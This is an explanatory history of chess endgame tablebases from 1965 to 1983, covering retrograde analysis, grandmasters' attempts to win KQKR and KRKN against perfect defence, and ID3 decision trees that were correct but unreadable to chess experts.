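# Chess endgame databases and machine knowledge that human experts could not absorb

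## How computers solved chess endgames exactly, 1965 to 1983

An endgame is the last phase of a chess game, after exchanges have cleared most of the board. An endgame table, also called a database or tablebase, is a computed list of every position that can arise with a given few pieces, with the correct result for each. Thomas Ströhlein finished the first such tables in Munich by 1970. Within ten years, artificial intelligence researchers were using them for experiments, and some, including Donald Michie's group at the University of Edinburgh, were more interested in expertise than in chess. A table holds complete and correct knowledge of a small subject, but strong players who played against one could not absorb much of it. When programmers compressed tables into compact rules, the rules were still correct, but chess experts could not understand them. This report therefore separates three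 questions that people usually treat as one: whether the machine is right, whether anyone can understand its rule, and whether a person can learn to play from it.

The first of these has an unusually clean answer in chess, and the other two depend on it.

### Pieces, plies and depth

A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that it cannot escape. If the player to move has no legal move but their king is not under attack, the game is a draw by stalemate. A pawn that reaches the far edge of the board promotes, meaning that its owner swaps it for a queen, rook, bishop or knight, nearly always a queen. The result of most endgames with a pawn depends on whether it will promote.

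Writers abbreviate endgames by listing their pieces. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983), an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, lists White's pieces first and then Black's, each in descending order of importance. K is a king, Q a queen, R a rook, B a bishop, N a knight and P a pawn, so KQKR is king and queen against king and rook, and KPK is king and pawn against a bare king. Squares have a letter for the file (a to h, left to right) and a number for the rank (1 to 8, upwards from White's side). KPa7KR is king and pawn against king and rook with the pawn on a7, one step from promotion. The same arrangement can be a win with White to move and a draw with Black to move, so a table treats these as two positions.

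A ply is one move by one side. In perfect play, the side with a win takes the shortest route to it and the other side holds out as long as possible. The depth of a position is the number of moves the win then takes. Depth depends on where you stop counting, which causes much confusion. Shapiro gives 19 moves as the longest win in KPK. Haworth (2013), in *Chess Endgame Records*, a catalogue of extreme positions, also gives 19 moves if the count stops when the pawn has safely promoted, but 28 if it continues to checkmate. The longest win in KRKN takes 27 moves if the count stops when White captures the knight or gives mate, and 40 if it stops only at mate.

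Under the fifty-move rule, a game can end as a draw if each side makes fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, traces the rule to a 1561 book by Ruy López and calls it controversial. The rule can turn a winning position into a draw. Alfred Crosskill argued in 1864 that KRBKR sometimes takes more than fifty moves to win, and a computer later confirmed it. The early tables ignored the rule, so "won" in a table means that a player can force a win if there is no move limit. With three or four pieces, the rule doesn't change any result because no win is long enough. With five it can, as in KBBKN, which Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories solved in 1983.

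### Starting from the end

People counted endgame positions before computers existed. Around 1900 Friedrich Amelung, who edited a chess column in Riga, published a rough tally of how many KRKN positions White wins in 2 to 5 moves, 5 to 10, and so on up to 30. He also credited the mathematician Theodor Molien with an earlier, exact count for a four-piece endgame. Stiller looked for Molien's complete results but could not find them in print.

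The method that computers use came from the RAND Corporation, the American research institute, where the mathematician Richard Bellman worked on dynamic programming, a way of solving a long chain of decisions from its last step backwards. Bellman (1964), in *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play*, applied it to chess and checkers. A journal printed the paper in 1965, and Haworth (2020), in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, attaches a copy. Let *p* be a position with White to move, and let *f(p)* be 1 if White wins, −1 if White loses and 0 if the game is a draw. Then

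*f(p)* = max min *f(p′)*,

where *p′* is the position after one White move and one Black reply, White chooses its move to make the value as large as possible, and Black chooses the reply to make it as small as possible. In principle that equation settles the whole game. In practice, Bellman noted, it is useless as it stands, because there are far too many positions to store.

The solution to this problem was to consider only kings and pawns, and to sort moves into two kinds. A king can step back, so a king move without a capture is reversible. Pawn moves and captures are irreversible. Until a player makes an irreversible move, only the kings change position, so the game stays within a set of at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions, which even a computer of 1964 could hold in fast memory. An irreversible move leads to another such set, with a pawn further up the board or gone. The computer could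 therefore solve the last sets first and use their values as the starting data for the earlier ones.

Bellman claimed this only for "the great majority" of pawn endings, because promoting a pawn to a queen does not always win. He predicted that endings that also had pieces would be solved "within ten years or so". This was about right, as E. A. Komissarchik and A. L. Futer had solved special cases of KQPKQ by 1974, but not the whole ending.

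Ströhlein's thesis was earlier still and took a different approach, leaving out pawns. Haworth dates its computations to 1967 to 1969, on a Telefunken TR4 in Munich. The thesis defined the algorithm using graph theory, with positions as points and moves as the lines between them, and solved KRK, KQK, KRKB, KRKN and KQKR. According to Haworth (2020), its results included the greatest depth, a list of the positions that reach it, and best moves. These are most of what later tables offered.

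### The algorithm

With about seven moves to consider at each turn and a longest win of 38 plies, an exhaustive search of a king and pawn against king (KPK) position would visit something like 7 to the power 38 positions, a number with 33 digits. Nearly all of that work would be repetition, because KPK has only about 200,000 distinct positions, counting both sides' turns. As Cox (2008) notes in *Play Chess with God*, with few pieces there may be very many sequences of moves but there are relatively few distinct positions. A program can therefore give each position one slot in memory and work it out only once.

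Shapiro sets out the procedure in a form due to Timothy Niblett, a colleague at Edinburgh. It is now known as retrograde analysis. In plain words, with White as the side trying to win:

1. Go through every position with Black to move. Mark with a 0 those that White has already won. Beside each of the others, write down how many legal moves Black has.
2. For every Black-to-move position just marked, take back each White move that could have led to it. Any White-to-move position reached this way that has no mark yet gets the next number up.
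3. For every White-to-move position just marked, take back each Black move that could have led to it, and lower the count beside the position you arrive at by one. If a count runs out, every move Black has leads to a loss, and that position gets the next number up.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round adds no new marks.

Steps 2 and 3 differ because White needs only one winning move, so one marked successor is enough to mark a position as won. Black is lost only if every move loses, so the program must wait until all the successors are marked.

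A small example is king and rook against king. The white king stays on b6, where it guards a7, b7 and c7, and 0 means checkmate.

| Mark (plies to mate) | To move | Black king | White rook | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | a8 | h8 | checkmate |
| 0 | Black | b8 | d8 | checkmate |
| 1 | White | a8 | h1 | rook goes to h8 |
| 1 | White | b8 | d1 | rook goes to d8 |
| 2 | Black | c8 | d1 | the only legal move is to b8 |
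| 3 | White | c8 | h1 | rook goes to d1 |
| 4 | Black | b8 | h1 | the legal moves are to a8 and c8, and both lose |

The last row shows why the program counts Black's legal moves. With the black king on b8 and the rook on h1, Black has two legal moves, so the count starts at 2. The program first reaches this position early on, by taking back the king's move to a8, where White mates at once. The count drops to 1, and the position stays unmarked because Black might still have a defence in moving to c8. Two plies further on, the program has marked the position with the king on c8 as a 3. It takes back that move too, the count drops to 0, and the position is marked 4. The mark reflects the longer defence, as it should under perfect play, because the program handles short wins before long ones. The first win it finds for White in any position is therefore always the quickest, and the last of Black's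 moves to be counted off is always the one that delays mate longest.

Positions that never get a mark are draws. With the rook on c8 next to a black king on b8 and Black to move, for example, Black's only legal move is to take the rook. Two bare kings are a draw, so that move never leads to a marked position and the count stays at 1. In general, if an unmarked position has Black to move, Black either has a move to another unmarked position or is in stalemate, which is a draw. If it has White to move, every move leads to an unmarked position. Black can therefore stay among unmarked positions forever, and White never wins.

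Shapiro estimates that solving all of KPK takes about 38 × 200,000, or 7.6 million, memory accesses, compared with the 33-digit figure for brute-force look-ahead from a single position.

### The tables themselves

According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Thompson's Databases*, Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, took up endgames because the chess master David Levy offered wagers in 1974 on whether a computer could play KRPKR perfectly. Thompson began with four pieces. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, recalls an explanation Thompson gave him, which follows the steps above. KQKR had 1.9 million positions and took half a day on a Bell Laboratories mainframe. More than 1.7 million positions received a number between 0 and 61, so the longest win takes White 31 moves. According to Haworth's records, those 31 moves are counted until White takes the rook or gives mate.

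Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns does not change the result, so the program can restrict one king to a triangle of ten squares. That leaves 462 ways to place the two kings. With 64 squares for each of the other two pieces, there are 462 × 64 × 64 = 1,892,352 positions, or about 1.9 million.

Because pawns move in only one direction, adding one to an endgame leaves only the board's left-right symmetry. A table for king and pawn against king (KPK) therefore needs 24 squares for the pawn (four files, six ranks) and 64 for each king, or 98,304 entries of one byte each. M. R. B. Clarke published a complete KPK table in 1977, recording for each position whether White wins and how long the win or draw takes. Researchers could then use the table to check other programs. A later check found that a program L. Harris wrote in 1975, which searched ahead from each position, classified about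 98 per cent of positions correctly.

Clarke counted 97,992 legal positions with Black to move, and Shapiro counted 83,622. Shapiro excluded 13,980 positions with the pawn already on the last rank, which belong to other endgames, and 390 that could not have followed any White move. In 388 of those 390, a pawn on its starting rank attacks the black king, but the pawn has never moved, so White's last move could not have created the attack. The other two are impossible for other reasons. Of the 83,622 remaining positions, 48,795 are wins for White, and the longest win takes 19 moves.

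| Table | Side to move | Legal positions | Won for White | Greatest depth (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPK | Black | 83,622 | 48,795 | 19, to promotion |
| KPa7KR | White | 209,718 | 129,825 | not recorded |

KPa7KR was harder to make than its size suggests. The pawn can promote and either side can capture, and each of these moves leads to a different endgame whose values the program needs beforehand, as in Bellman's layering. Shapiro obtained KQKR and KRKR from Thompson, but they covered positions with White to move and the algorithm needed Black to move. Two conversion programs each ran for about a week on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. For the main computation, Shapiro used a variant of the algorithm that accessed the disk less often but lost the depths. The finished table records only "won for White" or "not won", so it does not distinguish draws from Black wins.

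### How anyone knew the tables were right

An endgame table can't be tested by recalculating a few entries, as a table of logarithms can, because there is no practical way to calculate one entry without rebuilding a large part of the table. The algorithm is simple, which helps, but the programmer also has to supply the list of finished positions and a routine for taking moves back, and both have many unusual cases.

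Shapiro describes a few partial remedies. The easiest is to check the tables against something chess players already know. When Shapiro merged the queen and rook tables for the moment after promotion, exactly one of 670,172 legal positions was a win with a new rook but not with a new queen. It comes from a famous 1895 study, Saavedra's position, in which a queen would let Black force stalemate. The program found it without any information about the study. Shapiro calls this a useful source of confidence but "hardly a foolproof test", which seems fair, since a table could get Saavedra's position right and many others wrong.

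A stronger test is for someone else to build the table independently and compare the two byte for byte, though this takes twice the work and both builders may make the same mistake. In effect, this comparison has since happened for KPK. The deepest win in Shapiro's table has the white king on h3, the pawn on b2 and the black king on h5. Haworth's catalogue, which draws on tables that other people built decades later, lists the mirror image of that position, with the white king on a3, the pawn on g2 and the black king on a5.

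Shapiro could check the KPa7KR table against a rule for the same endgame, which a program had worked out from examples that human players supplied, without using the table. If the two disagreed about a position, at least one was wrong. This was a better check than a second copy of the table, because the rule and the table were made so differently that they were unlikely to be wrong in the same places.

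They did disagree, and in one case the table was wrong. The white king stands on a3, the white pawn on a7, the black king on a1 and the black rook on b8, with White to move. The table recorded a win for White, who can capture the rook with the pawn and promote. But promoting to a queen or a rook is stalemate, because the new piece controls the b-file, the white king covers a2, and the black king is not in check. Promoting to a bishop or a knight avoids stalemate but leaves White without enough force to mate. If White doesn't take the rook, Black wins. The builders had considered stalemate but dismissed it, assuming that White could always avoid it by promoting to a rook instead of a queen.

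The mistake did little damage to the rest of the table, but it shows what "exact" means here. Although the backward steps are as good as a proof, they start from a list that a person wrote, and an error in that list carries over to every position that depends on it. Shapiro warned against correcting one bad entry as an isolated accident without asking what kind of oversight had let it in.

### What a table contains

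To choose a move from a table, a program tries each legal move, looks up the resulting position and takes the best. Thompson's tables required this one-ply search whenever the stronger side was to move, because they stored only positions with the weaker side to move. They also did not distinguish draws from wins for the supposedly weaker side. A table without depths, such as the one for KPa7KR, is less useful for play because it shows which moves keep the win, but a player could make such moves indefinitely without getting closer to mate.

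With depths, a program plays won positions perfectly, but the table gives every drawn position the same entry, even though a human opponent may find some draws much harder to hold than others. Thompson told Friedel that in a drawn position the computer would not try to win. It would sometimes give up its queen for the rook, since the result was a draw either way.

The table also doesn't show why a position has its value. The textbook that the Edinburgh group used for KPK, by Averbakh and Maizelis, explains the endgame with two main ideas and about a dozen examples. One idea is the "square" of the pawn, the region the black king must be able to enter to catch the pawn. The other is a set of critical squares that win for White once the white king occupies one of them. Shapiro thought this account was clear, and complete for a human reader, but not detailed enough to specify correct play to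 a machine. The table has too much detail instead. In 36,958 of its 48,795 winning positions, about three-quarters, White can push the pawn safely to the last rank without moving the white king. That one sentence describes all of these positions, but the table lists them individually among the others, with only a number against each.

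## Strong players against the first tables, 1977 to 1980

Players had known since the eighteenth century that a queen beats a rook, and most thought it an easy win. The KQKR table let Thompson test whether they could do it against the best defence. In 1977 he challenged Walter Browne, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), to try against Thompson's chess program, Belle, which used the table and so never made an inferior move.

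### Browne's two games

According to Jansen's doctoral thesis, *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Carnegie Mellon University, 1992), Browne had the queen, with fifty moves and two hours of thinking time, and started from one of the positions where the win takes longest, 31 moves. *Browne v Belle*, an amateur's notes on the games by DavidMMIX, puts the win in 1978. Jansen, who checked both games move by move against the table, gives 1977, which seems the safer date.

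The table shows how many moves Browne wasted. A perfect move brings the win one move closer, for example from 20 moves away to 19. A move that leaves it 21 moves away instead has wasted two. Browne could waste 50 − 31 = 19 moves and still win in time. In the first game he had wasted 20 by his 33rd move, so he was 18 moves from the win with 17 left. He stopped at move 45, still nine moves from the win, and the game was a draw.

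Browne spent the next week on what Jansen calls "intensive preparation" and then tried again from virtually the same position, rotated on the board. This time he won on the fiftieth move, having wasted all 19 of his spare moves.

| | Moves played | Mistakes | Moves wasted | Wasted per move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 45 | 12 | 23 | 0.51 | draw |
| Second game | 50 | 12 | 19 | 0.38 | win on move 50 |

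Some of this was probably learning. But Jansen found that the two games ran a similar course until about move 31, with most of the mistakes in positions 14 to 20 moves from the win. He also suspected that Browne was slightly lucky at the end of the second. DavidMMIX describes the last 16 moves as one repeated pattern based on zugzwang, where a player would be safe if they could pass but has to move.

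The same pattern appeared years later in one of Jansen's own experiments. White has the king on d5 and the queen on a3, and Black has the king on b5 and the rook on b6. The black king has no legal move, so the rook must move. If it goes to b7, White checks on b3 and then on a4, which brings the black king to b6, and then moves the white king to d6. All four pieces now stand exactly one rank higher than before, and it is Black's turn again. Once a player such as Browne has found this pattern, he can repeat it without much calculation, and every step also follows the quickest win.

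### Why the defence surprised masters

*Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (Niblett, 1982), an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, reports that two International Masters (the title below grandmaster) also failed to show a win with the queen against Thompson's table, in Toronto, on an occasion it dates to 1978. One of them was Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess. Niblett's explanation is that the table's best defence often moved the rook far from its king, which accepted theory considered dangerous.

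There were good reasons for the theory. In a position that the French master Philidor published in 1777, White has the king on c6 and the queen on a5, Black has the king on b8 and the rook on b7, and Black is to move. If the rook goes to b2, the queen checks on e5 and attacks the rook at the same time, which is called a fork. If the rook goes to e7, a check on b4 does the same. Wherever the rook goes, White wins it within a few moves. Players who have seen this learn to keep the rook close to the king for as long as possible, and expect their opponents to do the same.

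In one of Jansen's experimental games, White has the king on e3 and the queen on c5, and Black has the king on f5 and the rook on a6, five files away. Black is in check, and the rook looks lost. If the king goes to e6 or g4, White wins the rook by forking it and the king from c4. But if the king goes to g6, White has no quick fork and needs 19 more moves even with perfect play. Niblett thought that masters missed such defences because they play by forming plans, and avoid lines too complicated to analyse that way. Human opponents would avoid these defences too, so the winning side would seldom have had to meet them.

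Jansen had some evidence for this from real games. In a collection of about 100,000 master games, 24 reached KQKR as a win for the queen, and the queen's side won them all without ever letting the win slip. But nearly a third of the queen's side's moves (79 of 245) were mistakes, and it wasted an average of 0.72 moves per move. The players with the rook did worse, giving away 0.83 moves per move. The mistakes roughly cancelled out, and the games finished slightly faster than with perfect play on both sides. This is probably why players thought the ending was easy.

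Play from a table contains no mistakes, so a master who wastes an average of 0.72 moves per turn gets 0.28 of a move closer to the win each turn, or 14 moves closer in fifty turns. At that rate, the win from Browne's starting position would take about 110 moves.

Masters didn't progress steadily, though. Fewer than about 7 moves from the win, they could see through to the end and made few mistakes. Between about 7 and 15 moves from it, they wasted a whole move or more for every move they played, so on average they made no progress. Further out, they made some. Jansen compares a depth of about 15 moves to a stable equilibrium, because masters drift towards it from both sides and tend to stay there while the fifty moves run out. Two masters whom Jansen tested against the table without preparation, starting 12 moves from the win, lost about half a move of ground with each move they played.

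### Which rules of thumb held up

No one can search 15 moves ahead in this ending, so people use rules of thumb. Since the table gives the right answer in every position, Jansen could check these rules one at a time. For each position where some move fitted a rule, he tested whether such a move was more likely to be the best one than a random legal move.

| Rule for the side with the queen | When following it beat a random choice |
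|---|---|
| Give check | 58% of positions overall, but mostly under 10 moves from the win or over 28 |
| Attack the rook | about a third of positions more than 10 moves from the win, fewer nearer to it |
| Threaten to win in two to four moves | about a quarter of positions |
| Move the king towards the enemy king | 10 to 28 moves from the win |
| Move the queen towards the rook | 5 to 10 moves from the win |

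The advice in chess books to drive the defending king to the edge and into the corner was fairly sound. The defending king is most often in the corner in positions 3 or 4 moves from the win, and usually near the centre in positions 25 to 30 moves from it. Checks were also better in one respect than the table above suggests, since even where a check was unlikely to be the best move, it left White closer to the win, on average, than a random move did.

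Attacking the rook and making threats did badly, although people do both all the time. Jansen attributes this to players learning their rules against other people, who overlook threats. Against an opponent that overlooks nothing, a threat is often a wasted move. People neglect the quiet moves that leave Black in zugzwang. Such moves are possible in only about 3 per cent of positions, but there they are very often best, and when they are, they are nearly always the only best move. No one can apply this as a rule, however, because recognising zugzwang in Jansen's exact sense requires the table.

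These are tests of single rules followed blindly. A good player combines several rules and knows when to drop one, so the figures don't measure how well a person's whole method works. They do suggest why masters went wrong in the middle depths, where the most familiar rules are unreliable, searching is impractical and books offer hardly any examples.

### A defender that chooses what people find hard

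If people's mistakes follow a pattern, a defender can use it. An ordinary table program always plays a move that holds out longest, but Jansen wrote programs that could choose a slightly shorter defence if a human was likely to go wrong against it. They looked two full moves ahead. At the human's turn, they took a weighted average over all the legal moves instead of assuming the best one, with extra weight for checks and attacks on the rook and less for quiet zugzwang moves. The first version could shorten its defence by as many as four moves in a single choice.

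In the position with the rook on a6, the longest defence is to move the king to g6, which leaves White 19 moves from the win. But White then has five equally good replies, all of which make the kind of short threat that people like. Moving the king to f6 shortens the defence to 18 moves, but White's only reply that preserves the 18-move win is a quiet king move to f3. Jansen's program gave up one move by choosing f6, and the human player, an International Master, lost four by attacking the rook from b5 instead.

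In all, seven people took part in the experiments, from club players to that International Master, along with the chess computer ChipTest. The people won only two of their 36 games, though many games stopped well before fifty moves. In the first series, four people and ChipTest played both the new program and one that always defended perfectly. All five made larger errors against the new program, wasting an average of 1.36 moves per move, up from 0.99 against the perfect defender. In a second series, with a revised program, the average rose from 0.95 to 1.28.

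So the programs did make the ending harder, but it is less clear that they defended it better, because they had to play inferior moves to draw the extra errors from their opponents. After subtracting what the programs gave away, the opponents' net loss per move was 0.94 in the first series, against 0.99 for perfect defence, and 0.99 in the second, against 0.95. Those differences are too small to mean anything. A third version, which could give up only one move at a time, looked more promising against two of its three opponents, but it played only a handful of games. Jansen says the experiments don't prove the case statistically, and relies partly on individual positions like the one above.

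About halfway through Jansen's experiment, the International Master studied KQKR in a few endgame books. Afterwards the player wasted 0.91 moves per move, down from 1.08, and the share of moves that were mistakes fell from 48 to 40 per cent. This improvement is about the size of Browne's, and with so few games it could easily be chance.

### Rook against knight

In KQKR, mistakes by the stronger side mostly delay the win. In KRKN, most positions are draws, and one careless move can throw away a win for good. The Edinburgh group had built its own table for this ending, and trusted it because it matched Thompson's table in every position. Niblett and Danny Kopec, a strong American player who worked with the group, published the paper *How Hard Is the Play of the King-Rook-King-Knight Ending?* in 1980. They found that perfect play was beyond chess masters, which the group hadn't expected.

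The textbooks were also wrong in places. They advised the weaker side to keep the knight next to its king, on the grounds that a separated knight is nearly always lost. In some positions in the table, the only move that draws takes the knight further away, and the natural move back towards the king loses.

Niblett also checked the analysis in Reuben Fine's 1941 endgame manual, including a position that the Arab player al-Adli had given a version of in the ninth century, when the king, rook and knight already moved as they do today. A chess magazine rediscovered the position in 1859 and analysed it wrongly, as did the later analyst whom Fine followed. After the first moves of Fine's main line, White has the king on b5 and the rook on h8, and Black has the king on a7 and the knight on b7. Fine rejected moving the rook to h7 because he thought Black could draw by moving the king to b8, but White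 then wins by moving the king to c6, and faster than in Fine's main line. Two moves later, Fine gave an exclamation mark to a rook move that increased the distance to the win from 11 moves to 17.

According to Niblett, that last mistake is typical of how masters play these endings. Fine's move kept the win and was part of a sensible plan to separate the knight from its king, but it was slow. Fine's main lines contained surprisingly few slow moves in the deepest positions, probably because usually only one move there keeps the win. Most of the slow moves came in shallower positions, where several moves win and an analyst doesn't need to look for the fastest.

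Kopec and Niblett's human opponents had to play rather than write analysis. Masters who took the rook's side in the deepest positions, where the win can take up to 27 moves, never won in these small trials. Chess theory had never explored these wins, so the players could not have learned them from books.

John Roycroft, an English endgame specialist, later passed similar tests after studying some of the very deep wins. Of all the successes against the early tables, his is the best evidence that a person can learn from one. Browne may have been lucky, and the improvement of the player in Jansen's experiments could be chance, but Roycroft won positions that every master in the earlier trials had failed to win, using knowledge that was missing from chess literature until computers produced it. He was one man with an unusual interest in the subject and time to study it, so we can't tell from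 his results how an ordinary master would do with the same preparation. We also can't tell whether he could have written down what he had learned in a form that others could use.

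## Correct decision trees that experts could not read, 1977 to 1983

In the 1970s, researchers outside chess who wanted to build programs from expert knowledge also found that the experts were bad at stating it.

### Why experts were a poor source of rules

An expert system is a program that gives advice at about the level of a human specialist, for example on a disease or a faulty machine, and explains the advice if the user asks. Its knowledge is usually stored as if-then rules, separate from the general program that applies them. That program finds the rules whose "if" part fits the case, chooses one, acts on it and repeats. To explain its advice, it lists the rules it used. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, the text of a talk from April 1984, made explanation part of the definition. Michie put programs that decided well but couldn't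 give reasons an expert could relate to in a different category, though they might still be valuable products.

The rules came from interviews in which a programmer, known as a knowledge engineer, asked a specialist how they made decisions and turned the answers into rules. In 1977 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called this step the bottleneck of the field. According to Shapiro, one working rule per person per day counted as adequate progress, and the largest collections built this way had not much more than 2,000 rules. By a 1977 estimate, a grandmaster knows about 50,000 chess patterns. Shapiro admits that one pattern isn't always one rule, but at one rule a day, writing 50,000 rules would take an engineer more than 130 years.

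Shapiro's explanation is that experts are not skilled at explaining what they do. A chemical company that hires someone to interpret mass spectra is paying for the interpretations, not for an account of how they are reached, and most experts have largely forgotten how they learned their trade. Michie went further and claimed that the harder a skill is, the larger the share of it that nobody, including the expert, can put into words. He said that "quite extensive tests" at Edinburgh had settled this, but the talk contains no figures from them.

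Experts do train apprentices, though, mostly with well-chosen examples. If a program could also learn from examples, the expert would only need to supply cases with the right answers. In computer induction, a program works out a general rule from such cases.

In the mid-1970s R. Chilausky, Barry Jacobsen and Ryszard Michalski at the University of Illinois compared two ways of building a program to diagnose 19 soybean diseases. Jacobsen was a plant pathologist who specialised in these diseases, and the rules the team wrote from his account correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 376 new cases. A program that had worked out its own rules from 307 diagnosed cases got only one of the 376 wrong. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93 per cent with the help of a computer, then adopted the rules the program had worked out from cases for his own reference.

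Bratko and Michie later used this result in *Some comments on rule induction* to answer a critic, B. P. Bloomfield, who had asked why experts who can't explain their skill should be any better at choosing examples. Their answer is fair, though the evidence comes from a single expert. The rise from 83 to 93 per cent also suggests that Jacobsen could put into words some of what he had first left out, once he had a way to test what he had said.

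In chess, an endgame table was a better source of examples than an expert. It had the right answer for every example, and researchers could check the finished rule against every position.

### How ID3 builds a tree

In 1978 Michie taught a graduate course at Stanford University and set the class a chess problem that the Edinburgh group had found too complex to program by ordinary means. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, tried it too. As a doctoral student in the 1960s, Quinlan had assisted the psychologist Earl Hunt, whose Concept Learning System was the first program to produce rules from examples. Michie thought computer scientists had overlooked the system because a psychologist had published it. By the end of term Quinlan had a program that solved the chess problem, and he developed it into ID3, short for Iterative Dichotomiser 3.

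ID3 handles classification, which means assigning a case to one of a few classes based on a description. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) gives diagnosis and the value of a chess position (won, lost or drawn) as examples. The description is a list of attributes, which are questions about the case with a few possible answers, such as "is the black king in check?". A decision tree is a branching series of these questions. You start with the question at the top and follow the branch for each answer until you reach a class.

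Shapiro explains ID3 with the example of deciding whether to use an umbrella. The three attributes are the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether you are sheltered, and whether you are already soaked. Only one of the 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations calls for the umbrella, when it is wet and you are neither sheltered nor soaked.

Without the "soaked" attribute, two of the twelve cases would have the same description (wet, not sheltered) but different verdicts. Such a clash usually means that the attributes leave out something that matters, which rearranging the tree can't fix. It can also mean that the expert misclassified an example. ID3 marks where in the tree the clash occurs, and people have to find the cause.

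Many different trees classify the same examples correctly, and some are much larger than others. ID3 tries to keep the tree small by choosing at each point the attribute that leaves the least uncertainty about the verdict. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a proportion *p* of the cases in a set *S* belong to one class and a proportion *q* = 1 − *p* to the other, then

*H(S)* = −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*.

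Entropy is 0 when all the cases have the same verdict and 1 when they are evenly divided. An attribute *A* splits *S* into smaller sets *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on, one for each answer. The information gain of *A* is the amount by which the split reduces the entropy on average, with larger groups counting for more:

*Gain(S, A)* = *H(S)* − Σ (|*Sᵢ*| / |*S*|) × *H(Sᵢ)*.

Here |*S*| is the number of cases in *S*. In the umbrella problem, one case in twelve has the verdict "use", so the starting entropy is 0.414. The three possible first questions compare as follows.

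| First question | Resulting groups ("use" : "don't use") | Average entropy left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | wet 1:3, dry 0:4, blustery 0:4 | 0.270 | 0.143 |
| Sheltered | no 1:5, yes 0:6 | 0.325 | 0.089 |
| Soaked | no 1:5, yes 0:6 | 0.325 | 0.089 |

Weather has the largest gain, so it goes at the top. The dry and blustery branches need no further questions, because all their cases have the same verdict. For the four wet cases, the program repeats the calculation with the other two attributes, which tie at 0.311. Shapiro's tree tests for shelter next and for being soaked last, but the opposite order would be just as good.

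Quinlan's main addition to Hunt's method was a way of dealing with very large numbers of examples. ID3 builds its tree from a small working set and brings in other examples only if the tree gets them wrong:

1. Choose some examples at random as the working set.
2. Build a tree that classifies all of them correctly.
3. Try the tree on all the other examples and note the exceptions, meaning those it gets wrong.
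4. If there are no exceptions, stop. Otherwise add some of them to the working set and go back to step 2.

Suppose the working set for the umbrella problem starts with three cases, one for each kind of weather, and you are neither sheltered nor soaked in any of them. Weather alone separates these cases, so the first tree tests only the weather, and its rule is to use the umbrella whenever it is wet. Three of the other nine cases are exceptions to this rule. If the program adds the one where it is wet and you are sheltered but not soaked, the next tree also tests for shelter. The only remaining exception is when it is wet and you are soaked but not sheltered. Adding that case produces the complete tree, so five of the twelve examples were enough.

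In each round, the program discards the old tree and builds a new one. Michie said this shocked many people, since humans prefer to patch their theories, but starting afresh worked better. A very hard problem could take 19 or 20 rounds.

If step 3 covers every possible case, the final tree is certain to be correct. If the program stops after testing a large sample, the tree may still contain errors. Quinlan proved, under certain assumptions, that the expected accuracy then depends on the number of examples in the training set, not on the total number of cases. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly on the size of the country.

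Describing positions by attributes shrinks the problem before ID3 starts, because many positions have the same value for every attribute. In Shapiro's figures for king and pawn against king (KPK), the 83,622 legal positions with Black to move had only 2,412 different sets of values, and a working set of 304 examples was enough to produce a completely correct tree. Such a tree can replace the table only for finding out who wins, because it doesn't contain the depth of each win.

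### Quinlan's rook-and-knight trees

The problem Michie took to Stanford was to decide whether a position in the rook-against-knight ending (KRKN), with the knight's side to move, is "lost in 2 ply". This means that whatever the knight's side plays, the rook's side can capture the knight or give checkmate on the next move. A master can tell in a few seconds, but it is hard to write a program that does so by recognising patterns.

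Quinlan went on to "lost in 3 ply", where the rook's side moves first and must have a move that leaves the knight's side lost in 2 ply. According to Michie, a chess master takes up to half a minute to judge whether a position qualifies, and occasionally gets it wrong.

For this problem Quinlan worked out 49 attributes. A table of the whole ending has about 1.9 million entries, but his training set had only 715 examples. ID3 took 34 seconds to build a tree from them on a Cyber 172, a large computer of the time. The tree had 177 nodes, 84 of them tests and 93 verdicts. Quinlan also spent months writing the best conventional program he could for the same task, one that searched ahead with the help of chess patterns. The tree ran five times faster.

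Michie's comparison of 34 seconds with months of work overstates what ID3 achieved, because people had found the 49 attributes that the tree relied on, as Michie concedes in passing. ID3 was very good at working out how to combine these chess ideas. The importance of the attributes is clearer from a simpler endgame, king and rook against king. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994) lists 28,056 positions by the squares of the pieces, without any attributes of Quinlan's kind. The accompanying note describes the task as demanding, because the rules that programs produce from such bare descriptions are typically complex.

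### Beal's 48 rules

In 1977 Don Beal had already published a program for an easier endgame, king and pawn against king (KPK), that decided whether any position was won or drawn. Its table of 48 rules was correct, very compact and exceptionally fast, but Shapiro, drawing on a review by Danny Kopec, describes the rules as "completely opaque to human inspection".

KPK is almost trivial for a master, so the difficulty of the subject can't have been the reason. Anyone who understood the endgame could tell which positions were won and so check Beal's verdicts one at a time, but they couldn't see why those 48 rules produced them.

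In the same year Max Bramer wrote a KPK program that used about 20 rules to choose the best move for White in any position. The rules came from his own knowledge of the game, and Shapiro counts them as a model of the interview method, with Bramer as both the chess expert and the programmer. Twenty rules are fewer than 48, but this hardly seems enough to explain the difference, especially as Bramer's program did more.

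### One chess master and one tree

The most famous report of an unreadable rule concerns Quinlan's 177-node tree. In the 1984 talk, Michie said that the tree ran fast and accurately but was "just a total blackout" to the chess master who saw it, without even "a few glimmers of sense here and there".

That is nearly all there is on record. Michie doesn't name the master, say how long they looked at the tree, or say whether anyone had first explained the 49 attributes. The explanation matters because Quinlan's trees used terse labels such as "r>>k" for a rook bearing on the king, and most grandmasters would not understand a page of those, whatever the logic behind them. Michie also doesn't mention any task, such as predicting the tree's verdict on a new position or finding an altered branch, so we have only the master's impression.

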